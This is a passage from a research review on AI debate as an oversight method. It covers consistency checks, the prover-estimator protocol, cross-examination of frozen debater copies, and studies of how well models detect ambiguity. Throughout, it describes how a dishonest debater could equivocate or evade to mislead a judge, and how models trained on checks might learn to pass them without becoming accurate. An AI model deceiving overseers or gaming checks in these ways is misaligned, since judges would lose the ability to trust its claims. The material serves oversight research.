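| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency correlated with accuracy overall, but the first three rules in the table, which are the easiest to apply to a debater, gave little useful signal on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

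Later work found the same broad pattern in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two adjacent ranges, but 0.8167 instead of 0.7833 for the two combined. The profit a trader could guarantee by betting against such inconsistencies varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores, which measure forecast accuracy, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Even so, ranking the models by guaranteed profit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

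Their score covers a whole set of forecasts at once instead of one rule at a time. The advantage, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, comes from Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities fits some possible probability distribution if and only if no combination of bets guarantees a profit against it. If a model passes, the answers tested therefore contain no other inconsistency of this kind.

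How the researchers asked their questions greatly affected consistency. They normally put each question to the model in a separate session. When they put all 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, even one about a phone battery being at 70%, increased inconsistency. A model that can see its related answers side by side can make them agree. This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models scored very well on consistency between the possible outcomes of a single event. Anyone checking a debater should therefore ask each question separately, and for the same reason should question a copy that cannot see the rest of the debate.

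Training a model to be more accurate can make it more consistent too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the outcomes of news events, rewarding it only for accurate and well-calibrated predictions. They found that its long-term forecasts also became more consistent.

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy a chosen rule, the forecasts satisfied that rule better, but they did not reliably become more accurate or satisfy other rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by training a second model to read the reasoning of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 across several related questions and revise the probabilities together. This cut consistency violations by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access to the reasoning,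 the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. An untrained language model given the same task removed every violation they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Reconciling two answers helps only if the model keeps the better one, and it needs the reasoning behind both to tell which that is.

### Three checks on a debater

The same framework can test a debater's claims. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater claims that the iceberg's displacement increases when the trapped air escapes. A judge's assistant could pair that claim with another sentence and ask the debater about each one separately.

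| Check | Second sentence | What the true answers must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The iceberg displaces more water than before. | Both true or both false |
| Negation | The iceberg's displacement stays the same or falls. | Exactly one true |
| Consequence | The ice and any air inside it together displace more water than before. | If the claim is true, so is the consequence |

If the sentences are related in the way the check assumes, a violation proves that the debater has given at least one false answer. It doesn't show which answer is false or that the debater was dishonest, since the debater may have made a mistake or answered at random. The result is still useful to the judge, because the debater's argument may depend on one of those answers.

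When a sentence has two readings, a consistency violation can reveal an ambiguity rather than a false statement. Suppose the debater accepts the claim about displacement but denies the consequence. Both answers are true if "the iceberg" in the claim means only the ice. The violation then shows that the debater is relying on this reading, on which the water does not spill over. Fluri and colleagues list this kind of case as a weakness of their method, since an automatic paraphrase may plausibly describe a different event from the original. Someone looking for equivocation wants to find such cases, even though they are a nuisance when testing forecasts.

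However, most consistency checks would miss the ambiguity in the iceberg argument, because its steps are consistent as sentences. The debater can assert each step and deny its negation without breaking any rule of logic or probability. A loose rewording that keeps the words "the iceberg" also keeps the ambiguity.

The consequence in the table works because its wording allows only one reading. A debater who denies it leaves the step from displacement to spilled water without support, and one who accepts it makes a plainly false claim, since the total does not change, which the opponent can attack directly. To write such a question, someone has to notice that "the iceberg" might or might not include the air. Consistency checks therefore work best with an ambiguity detector, whose disambiguations could serve as the questions.

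*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports something close to a negation check on debaters. Ten models held 60 policy debates, and each debater privately rated its chance of winning after every speech. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should sum to about 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both sides ended above 75%. Because the two sides were different models, this shows only that at least one of them was overconfident. When a model debated a copy of itself, both copies ended above 75% in 35% of debates, so the same model gave incompatible answers. This never happened when the researchers told the copies that each had exactly a 50% chance. The models are from early 2025 or before, and they rated their chances of winning rather than the claims under debate.

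Andrews recommends testing a model's consistency within a single role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. In a debate, two copies of a model assigned to opposite sides will constantly contradict each other, which proves nothing about either copy. A fair check would put both questions to copies defending the same answer.

### Building the check into the rules

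A debate's rules can reward a debater for predicting an inconsistency, instead of relying on checks added from outside. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, does this. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims to break down further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

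Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 90%, and the prover says this is too high. The estimator then gives the supporting claims probabilities that together imply only 70% for the original claim. On average, the prover earns the difference, 0.2, multiplied by a weight that normally increases from round to round. Until the last round, nobody has to know the true probability, because the protocol only compares the estimator's numbers with each other.

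In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's number with a human judgment. Without that comparison, an estimator could give false probabilities without penalty as long as they were consistent with each other. The increasing weights ensure that an honest prover who loses points to such an estimator early on can win back more than it lost when the last round is scored.

The mathematics assumes that every smaller claim has one correct answer, but "The iceberg's displacement increases" can be read in two ways that have different answers. An estimator could reasonably give it a high probability on one reading while the prover's argument depends on the other. The protocol would not detect an inconsistency, because the same sentence appears in both places with the same probability. It would need a way to settle what each claim means before the estimator assigns a probability.

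### Consistent and wrong

Some very bad forecasters pass every consistency check. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No combination of bets guarantees a profit against that forecaster, because the forecasts would be right in one possible outcome. Paleka and colleagues note that a model could satisfy their negation and rewording rules by answering 50% to every question.

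The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, applied a concept the same way when producing an answer and when evaluating it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then had to solve the new version. The researchers also measured how often each model repeated medical errors that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for standard benchmark scores.

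Ten models from a few companies are a small sample. The finding also concerns agreement between a model's own answers and evaluations, not the probability rules that Paleka and colleagues used. That difference may explain why consistency was associated with accuracy in one study and with error in the other. A model that always applies a wrong medical rule will be more consistent than one that applies it only sometimes. Either way, a judge should not treat passing consistency checks as evidence that a debater is right.

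Training could make the record even less informative. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained to satisfy consistency measures might learn to do so without becoming more accurate. They suggest having an adversary invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. A debater that loses whenever it fails a check has the same incentive to learn to pass the checks, so a fixed and predictable list would soon stop being useful.

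Consistency checks can help catch equivocation even if consistency doesn't guarantee truth. A debater who keeps to one reading of every term can still argue for a false conclusion, but only by asserting something false or making a bad inference on that reading. The opponent can then challenge that claim or inference without its meaning shifting. Even an imperfect check would help if it made switching between readings riskier than defending one of them.

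### Certifying that two sentences mean the same

These checks depend on the inputs actually standing in the relation P. In chess, the rules guarantee that a rotated board without pawns is equivalent to the original. In ordinary language, someone has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a mistake makes a correct pair of answers look like a contradiction. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but admit that they may have missed some bad ones. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o generate most of the related questions, then used another language model call to reject those that did not fit the intended relation.

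An entailment model can also certify that a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) takes the probability that the original entails the rewrite and the probability that the rewrite entails the original, and scores the pair by the lower of the two. Both directions are necessary because a rewrite that drops information can still be entailed by the original. For example, "The tub overflowed when the air escaped" entails "the tub overflowed", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one because it leaves out when the tub overflowed.

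Consistency checks often raise false alarms. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), three researchers examined 967 reported violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. Some of the false alarms came from questions with several right answers. For example, a model might call David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" in one answer and its writer in another, and an automatic comparison could flag the two as a contradiction.

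Ambiguity makes certification hardest in the cases that matter most for a debate. An entailment model or human certifier relying on one reading of "the iceberg" may certify two sentences as equivalent when they differ on the other reading. Negation is much easier to certify, because putting "it is false that" in front of a claim reverses it on either reading. But for the same reason, a debater who equivocates can pass a negation check. Questions that fix a reading would expose the shift in meaning, but someone has to establish that the argument needs that reading.

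## The case for questioning the debater instead

Ambiguity detectors and consistency checks both rely on an outsider to notice that "the iceberg" might or might not include the trapped air. Barnes and colleagues, who ran the iceberg debates at OpenAI, wanted the opposing debater to notice this instead. The opponent knows as much physics as the debater who equivocates and has a strong incentive to expose the trick. But the opponent had no quick way to show it to the judge, so the researchers changed the rules to provide one.

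In an interview about this work on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021), Barnes argued that when two physicists each tell a layperson that the other has made a mistake, even a very careful listener can't tell which alleged mistake to investigate, but the physicists can. She concluded that the rules should let the debaters choose where the argument goes next, and deduct a small part of their score for choosing. An honest debater regains the points on reaching the flaw, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find. On this view, a detector that doesn't understand the physics is no better than the layperson at choosing what to investigate. It can report that a phrase has two readings, but not which step fails on each.

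### Why ambiguous arguments can't simply lose

In the earliest debates, which used free text and had few rules, the dishonest debater often avoided the question. For example, when the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of its own. The researchers tried making debaters commit to specific claims, but a debater could still choose a convenient reading of a specific claim later.

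A penalty for ambiguity would fall on honest debaters as well as dishonest ones. A debater had 250 characters for a claim and everything supporting it, and a precise statement about displacement has to specify several things. Even "weight" has two readings in the iceberg debate, the force pressing down and the mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. An honest debater will leave some of these choices unstated, and a dishonest opponent could then win by listing them.

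The same objection applies to any rule that counts a detector's flags against a debater. The detector for political claims flagged most of the text it was given, so such a rule would penalize most honest arguments.

### Asking a copy that can't see what comes next

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave up on this because an opponent can take the argument in too many directions for anyone to list them all. The solution came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. It asks for a commitment only where the opponent wants one:

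1. A debater makes a claim, and the system saves a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent writes a question about the claim, in at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters, without having seen anything that happened later in the debate.
4. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, to copies that can't communicate with each other.
5. The opponent decides which step of the argument to attack, and can quote one of the answers to the judge.

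This is easy to arrange with language models. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can query the same model with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its context. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge doesn't have to spend time on it until someone quotes from it.

In the two-step argument from X to Y, each copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it can't tell which reading of X it will need. If the copies consistently choose one reading, the opponent attacks the step that fails on that reading. If their answers vary, the opponent can show the judge a contradiction. Copies that picked between two readings at random would give ten matching answers only once in 512 attempts, on average. The judge is instructed to assume that one debater is completely honest, so clear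 evidence of misleading answers should decide the debate.

The team's example uses the debater who counts five primes up to 10. The honest side asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of "<", ">" and "=". The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and up to 10, so the honest side attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest side would have attacked the addition instead.

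### The iceberg debater under questioning

In the iceberg case, "the iceberg's displacement" could mean the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three responses.

| What the copies answer | What the honest debater does |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Attacks the step to spilled water, which needs the total displacement to rise |
| The ice and the air | Attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking |
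| Neither, or no clear answer | Rewords the question to meet the complaint, then quotes the evasion to the judge |

The researchers expect the honest side to win reliably in the first two cases, but only hope it will in the third. They argue that a debater has to say something specific to advance its case. If a copy declines to say whether a claim is true because the question "is framed in the wrong way", the debater can't later build on that claim without the opponent quoting the refusal.

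Questioning the debater works if the judge can tell an evasive answer from a careful one, which isn't always easy. "Displacement" can also mean the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, so an honest physicist might also reject both options. A judge who doesn't understand the subject could mistake a necessary correction for a dodge, or the reverse.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The researchers also made the theoretical claim that cross-examination expands the set of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. These are complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, with polynomial memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. NEXP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a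 computer could check in exponential time. It includes everything in PSPACE and is thought to include much more.

Irving and colleagues proved the original result by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. For any problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could find the best moves by trying every possible debate in turn, using only about as much memory as one transcript.

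Cross-examination gets around this by letting the debaters refer to something far larger than the transcript. Suppose the computation has 2⁴⁰ steps, roughly a trillion, which is too many to check directly. The judge can't read a full description of any state, but a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate can answer questions about single bits, such as the seventh bit of the state at step 500 billion. If the copy has a usual answer to every such question, those answers form a complete record of the computation, even though no one has written it down.

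By assumption, the honest debater can predict the whole record. It finds a step where the record breaks the machine's rules and steers the debate there in 40 halvings. The two sides then disagree about a few bits that the judge can read. If the dishonest debater states them as they are in the record, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater asks the early copy for that bit several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

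The proof assumes conditions that real debates don't meet. The judge is an algorithm, both sides play perfectly, and both have unlimited computing power, which Barnes called "a totally unreasonable assumption" in the interview. The honest debater also has to know everything its opponent knows. A reader of the write-up objected that two copies of a model might each spend their effort on their own side of the case. The reply was that the debaters could share internal activations as well as weights, though that detail was uncertain. These assumptions matter a great deal for a record of a trillion states, but not much for the iceberg, where the honest side can ask before deciding what to attack.

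The honest debater, with limited computing power, may be unable to find the error in the record. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists as unsolved even with cross-examination.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras obtained a more realistic but more limited guarantee. In their protocol with cross-examination, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to an alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that place. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs time proportional to about T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays fixed however large T is. The guarantee covers only arguments that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments very accurately.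 *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses "cross-examination" to mean pointing to a single error in this way, without questioning copies of the debater, so a theorem about "cross-examination" may not apply to the OpenAI rule.

### Where the rule could fail

Barnes and colleagues worked out their argument for ambiguity that a single question can resolve. They hoped the method would extend to concepts too large to define in the space available, but called their reasoning for this "hand-wavy". A copy of the debater may have one definite meaning in mind that would take pages to explain. The opponent can learn a great deal about it by asking repeated questions, but the judge still has to understand whatever the opponent quotes.

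The rule also creates odd incentives for a dishonest debater. Its copies need to agree with each other, because contradictions lose, but the opponent must not be able to predict which reading they will agree on. Since the opponent is the same model, it can work out anything the copies can. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates have no secret way to coordinate but lose unless they make the same move. They suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would stick to, and that training on it could be unstable.

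Another weakness is that the opponent chooses which answer to quote. Suppose an honest debater's copies give a careless answer one time in 20. In ten attempts, a dishonest opponent would get at least one such answer about 40% of the time, and could present it as the debater's position. Showing the judge all ten answers would largely remove this problem, but the judge would have more to read.

### How little anyone has tested it

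Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination "seems promising in several practical examples", but they do not compare debates with and without it. The team first planned statistical comparisons using crowdworkers, then switched to debating among themselves, which showed them faster what was going wrong. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the earlier debates as small-scale experiments on tricky questions.

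The debaters were people, so the researchers couldn't copy them. When a debater gave a surprising answer about an earlier claim, the players went back to that round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there, relying on each other's good faith. The researchers also designed a version with teams of two, in which an absent teammate would return to answer the question, but they had not tried it.

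In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics and deception to play dishonest debaters in a planned pilot. They would face trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes to decide. By the time of the interview, Barnes thought that changing the rules had fixed the ambiguity problem. Barnes had watched many of these debates, so the opinion was informed, but it is weak evidence about models trained to win.

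A non-exhaustive search found no later controlled test of questioning earlier copies of a debater. Recent experiments have used simpler formats. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a proposer and a critic exchange speeches. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each side made three speeches of up to 100 words, and the prompt told debaters to keep to a line of reasoning that fitted their general position. This was meant to stop them from exploiting ambiguity, though the specific worry was that two truthful models would express the same view in different words. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists adding cross-examination to prover-estimator debate as an open problem.

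The nearest test comes from outside debate, in *LM vs LM* (2023), where one language model questioned another to check whether a factual claim the second had made was wrong. The examiner asked six or seven questions on average, including questions about what would have to be true if the claim were correct. It reached no clear verdict on 9–15% of claims. This shows that models of 2023 could do this kind of questioning, but the model being questioned was not trying to win a debate by changing what its words meant.

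### What a detector could add

Cross-examination only works if the opponent asks the right question. A capable and honest opponent usually would. But an opponent trained to win might neglect careful questions if cruder persuasion works, as it did in the Google DeepMind training runs, and in some debates both sides may be dishonest. A detector could then suggest which term to ask about and offer its disambiguations as possible answers. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) automates a related task by breaking a model's explanation into short statements, writing yes-or-no questions about them, and checking the model's replies against the answers the explanation implies. If a debater's defence of "the displacement increases" mentions only ice, the same method would predict the answer "only the ice". If the early copy answered differently, that would be worth showing to the judge.

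A detector could also compare the answers. Readers of the OpenAI write-up noted that "dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer when the difference doesn't matter, which an entailment model could check. Answers to yes-or-no questions are easier to compare, but a dishonest debater could have every copy answer "yes". One reader suggested reversing the question at random, so that half the copies are asked whether "the iceberg" includes the trapped air and the other half whether it excludes the air. A debater who always answered "yes" would then contradict itself.

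## Whether current models recognise ambiguity

A tool that suggests questions for cross-examination, or that warns the judge directly, has to detect when a claim has more than one reading. GPT-4 was poor at this in 2023. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested later models on single sentences and questions, and the results vary widely. Given nearly the same instruction, GPT-4o detected 83% of the ambiguous sentences in one dataset and none in another. Results also depend heavily on whether and how researchers ask the model about ambiguity.

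### When researchers ask directly

The simplest test is to show a model a question and ask whether it is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) reports such a test on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the AmbigQA dataset. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The annotators had also rewritten the ambiguous questions as 2,460 more specific ones, each meant to have a single reading. The prompt defined ambiguity, then asked for a verdict, an explanation and a list of any competing readings.

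Eight of the ten models correctly flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but they also flagged between 41% and 68% of the clear ones. The table gives both rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Single-reading rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 49.4% |
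| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

A model that flagged questions at random would have the same rate in the first two columns, and Qwen2.5-14B nearly does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated ambiguous from clear questions best, by 24 percentage points. The other models flagged too many questions, whereas GPT-4 flagged too few and missed 85% of the ambiguous ones. Its flags were more informative, though, because it was 2.5 times as likely to flag an ambiguous question as a clear one, compared with 1.5 times for GPT-4.1.

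Annotators may have overlooked some real ambiguities in the clear questions, which would make the models look worse than they are. This is less likely to explain the results in the last column, because the annotators wrote the rewrites specifically to remove the ambiguity. All of these models are now old, though the two Claude models may be newer than the others. The paper calls them 3.5 almost throughout, but one table lists them as 4.5.

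At GPT-4.1's rates, a debate with 39 claims, four of them ambiguous, would produce about 21 flags, of which 18 would be false alarms.

When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages about each question, the share of questions GPT-4o flagged fell to 62.4% for ambiguous questions and 35.8% for clear ones. They suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question had an answer, without checking whether it still had several readings. This may be part of the reason, but the gap between the two rates widened for nine of the ten models, so the passages also helped those models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. This supports showing a detector the nodes around a claim as well as the claim itself.

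The models also explained ambiguity by saying that several people or things share a name more often than people did, and less often by saying that a question leaves its scope open, as "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" does. The ambiguity of "the iceberg" is closer to the second kind.

### A trade-off between misses and false alarms

Changing the prompt can make a model that misses most ambiguities flag them everywhere. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, September 2025) showed this with pronouns. In "Hannah told Jasmine that she impersonated Natalie", most readers take "she" to be Hannah, because Jasmine would already know what she herself had done. In "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter", "she" could be either Ruth or the aunt. The researchers asked models who the pronoun referred to in 968 ambiguous and 962 clear sentences.

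| Prompt | GPT-4o: ambiguity detected | GPT-4o: clear pronoun resolved | Llama 3.1 70B: ambiguity detected | Llama 3.1 70B: clear pronoun resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22.9% | 87.7% | 3.7% | 90.3% |
| Answer "ambiguous" if you find it so | 83.4% | 41.9% | 5.5% | 86.2% |
| Think step by step, then decide | 93.3% | 17.1% | 75.2% | 42.9% |
| "Wait, can the ambiguity here be resolved?" | 99.6% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 63.8% |

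The last prompt implies that there is an ambiguity, and GPT-4o answered as if there were one nearly every time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was no better at combining ambiguity detection with the ability to resolve clear pronouns. With the second prompt, it detected 73.2% of the ambiguities and resolved 41.6% of the clear pronouns.

People scored 78.5% and 76.8%, but the scoring favoured them. They could answer "probably Hannah", which counted as correct for a clear sentence and as detecting the ambiguity in an ambiguous one. With these prompts, the models had to choose between a name and "ambiguous". Shore and colleagues also acknowledge that more context could change the preferred reading of the clear sentences, so some of the models' caution was reasonable.

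The same study included a small test on 62 pairs from AmbiEnt, the entailment benchmark. GPT-4o could answer "ambiguous" but never did so for the ambiguous items, although a similar prompt had made it overcautious about pronouns. When asked to stop and consider whether it had enough context, it detected 21% of the ambiguous items. A prompt that gives a good balance on one kind of sentence may therefore fail on another, so anyone building a detector for debates would have to tune it on debates.

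The problem extends to technical writing. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (April 2026) tested models on programming requirements, both in their original clear form and with ambiguities added. Only about half of the models' flags were on the ambiguous versions. The models were also weak at locating the ambiguity, and a judge would need its location to act on a flag.

### When nobody mentions ambiguity

Su and Cardie also had the ten models answer the questions. GPT-4.1 had called 75.5% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous when asked, but it requested clarification for only 0.3% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, 4.9%, but it requested clarification slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often when they were given the Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this, because the people who rate a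 model's responses tend to prefer a direct answer.

Newer models behave in much the same way. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (November 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on unclear requests in conversations with a simulated user. The user had a fixed list of preferences and revealed one only when a model asked about it or got it wrong. On AmbigQA questions, which averaged 1.26 points to settle, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation.

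Telling GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity cut this to 0.28, but repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation. Irrelevant questions also became much more common, and the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2. The share of conversations free of all these faults fell from 31.8% to 24.6%. But for requests to draw charts from data, the same instruction raised that share from 19.9% to 29.6%.

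The researchers then wrote a more careful prompt based on mistakes in 600 conversations, some from a GPT-5.4 setup that assumed too much and some from one that asked too much. The new prompt produced the highest share of clean conversations in all three of their datasets, including 39.5% on AmbigQA. Instructions alone can therefore reduce both kinds of error somewhat, though most conversations still contained at least one fault.

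*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) tests the most recent models in any of these studies. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions, and 17 models answered them, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one question, a speaker promises a long backstory, the other replies, "Drop the lore man," and the model has to say what the reply means. It could be a request to tell the story or to leave it out. For full marks, the model must give both readings without any hint that there are two.

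Foster and colleagues found that even the strongest models struggled with ambiguity, while all the models did best on logical relations between statements. The questions often test several skills at once, so a low score may have more than one cause. Still, this combination is bad for judging debates, because a model that follows each inference but overlooks a second reading would accept the iceberg argument.

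A flagging tool can explicitly ask a model about ambiguity, so it could still work even if models don't mention ambiguity unprompted. The omission matters more for the judge. These results suggest that a model judge that is only asked which debater is right will usually settle on one reading without mentioning another.

### Larger and newer models

*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's size and version help it recognise ambiguity. The dataset, released in May 2026, contains 5,712 short Chinese sentences and phrases built on 18 grammatical patterns, of which 2,414 are ambiguous and 3,298 are clear. In English, an equivalent pair would be "saw the child with a telescope", which is ambiguous, and "saw the child with a bag", which has the same pattern but is clear because a bag can't be used for seeing.

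Twelve open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families answered "yes" or "no" to whether each item was ambiguous. Always answering "no" would have been right 57.7% of the time. Only two models beat that, and the better of them, Qwen2.5-14B, reached 62.7%. The larger Qwen2.5-32B got 50.0%, and the newer Qwen3-32B got 51.6%. Gemma3-4B scored 42.5%, almost the same as always answering "yes".

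When the researchers instead showed the models two sentences and asked which was more ambiguous, all twelve scored between 50.6% and 55.8%, where guessing would score about 50%. On an older set of sentences, mostly collected from the internet, several models scored well below chance because they usually picked the clear sentence.

These are small and medium-sized models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Within that range, more parameters or a higher version number didn't reliably help. The results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

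Explicit reasoning helped somewhat, but ambiguity remained hard to detect. A one-word answer gives a model no room to look for a second reading, and Mo and colleagues warn that such tests may underestimate what models can do. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models favoured one answer less heavily. Most did better on average across the two classes, though often with a lower share of correct answers overall.

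The written reasoning of Qwen3-32B shows where it went wrong.

- **It saw only one reading.** One Chinese phrase can mean "the gardener who tends the garden" or "take care of the garden's gardener". The model found the first and concluded that no other existed.
- **It blamed the wrong thing.** It called a sentence about scientific evidence ambiguous because people might interpret such an abstract concept differently. That is vagueness, not ambiguity.
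- **It dismissed a reading it had found.** For a phrase meaning either "all the damaged machinery" or "completely damaged machinery", it listed both, decided that the first was more natural, and answered that the phrase was clear.

The third mistake would be the most damaging in a debate, because a dishonest debater may rely on the less natural reading. It should also be the easiest to avoid, since a tool could prompt the model to list every reading the grammar allows and leave the judge to decide which ones matter.

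### Which kinds of ambiguity models miss

In *Trick or Neat* (June 2025), Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues compared kinds of ambiguity. They altered 40 ambiguous sentences to get 1,529, of which 671 were ambiguous. Some were ambiguous because of their grammar, some because a word had several meanings, and some because words sounded alike. Four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judged the sentences under eight prompts.

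| Model | Grammar | Word meaning | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.6% | 49.1% | 78.1% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 36.0% | 40.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 46.2% | 36.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | 52.5% | 26.8% | 24.7% |

These accuracies depend heavily on how many sentences in each group were ambiguous. Gemma, for example, labelled almost every sentence ambiguous. It came first on grammar only because about half of those sentences were ambiguous, and it came last on the other two groups, where most were clear.

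Altering the sentences revealed more. Starting from "The man saw the woman with the telescope", the researchers replaced "telescope" with a synonym such as "binoculars", which keeps both readings, or an unrelated word such as "book", which leaves only one plausible reading. They also tried rhyming words, such as "gyroscope". Most models did worst on the unrelated and rhyming words. They kept calling the sentence ambiguous after the ambiguity had gone, as if they recognised the textbook example and not the feature that made it ambiguous. The grammar of "saw the woman with the book" still permits both readings, so the mistake is pedantic, but a judge would soon tire of such flags.

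When asked to write out the possible readings of an altered sentence, some models gave the readings of the original sentence instead. Others gave nonsensical readings, including one in which a mug saw a woman using a telescope.

Stronger models seemed at first to do better in a study of business decisions. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (March 2026), Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu wrote 30 scenarios in which a manager's instructions were unclear. The scenarios covered four types of problem: missing context, imprecise definitions such as "highly effective", conflicts between goals, and ambiguous wording such as "all new and underperforming channels", which could mean channels that are both or channels that are either.

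Each scenario contained three of the four types, and the prompt explained the types, gave examples and told the models to name exactly three. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named 95.6% of the types present, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2%, GPT-5.1 87.8% and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3%. But choosing three types at random would give 75% on average, because the models only had to decide which type to leave out. DeepSeek left out the wrong type in half of the scenarios.

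Every model had an F1 score above 0.93 for imprecise definitions. These were present in 23 of the 30 scenarios, so a model that always named them would have scored 0.87. The category also includes mere vagueness. The models did worse on ambiguous wording, which is much closer to equivocation. The following counts are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Flagged where present (22 scenarios) | Flagged where absent (8 scenarios) | F1 |
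|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 0 | 0.927 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18 | 5 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14 | 3 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 12 | 7 | 0.585 |

A model that named ambiguous wording every time would have scored 0.85, higher than every model except Gemini. DeepSeek named it more often when it was absent than when it was present. Eight scenarios are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. Requiring models to name exactly three types also distorts both columns, because a model that leaves out one type has to name the others. Still, Gemini's result is the best sign in any of these studies that a model can find ambiguous wording without many false alarms. It is unclear whether Gemini could do this without being told how many problems to look for.

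### What models compute but do not report

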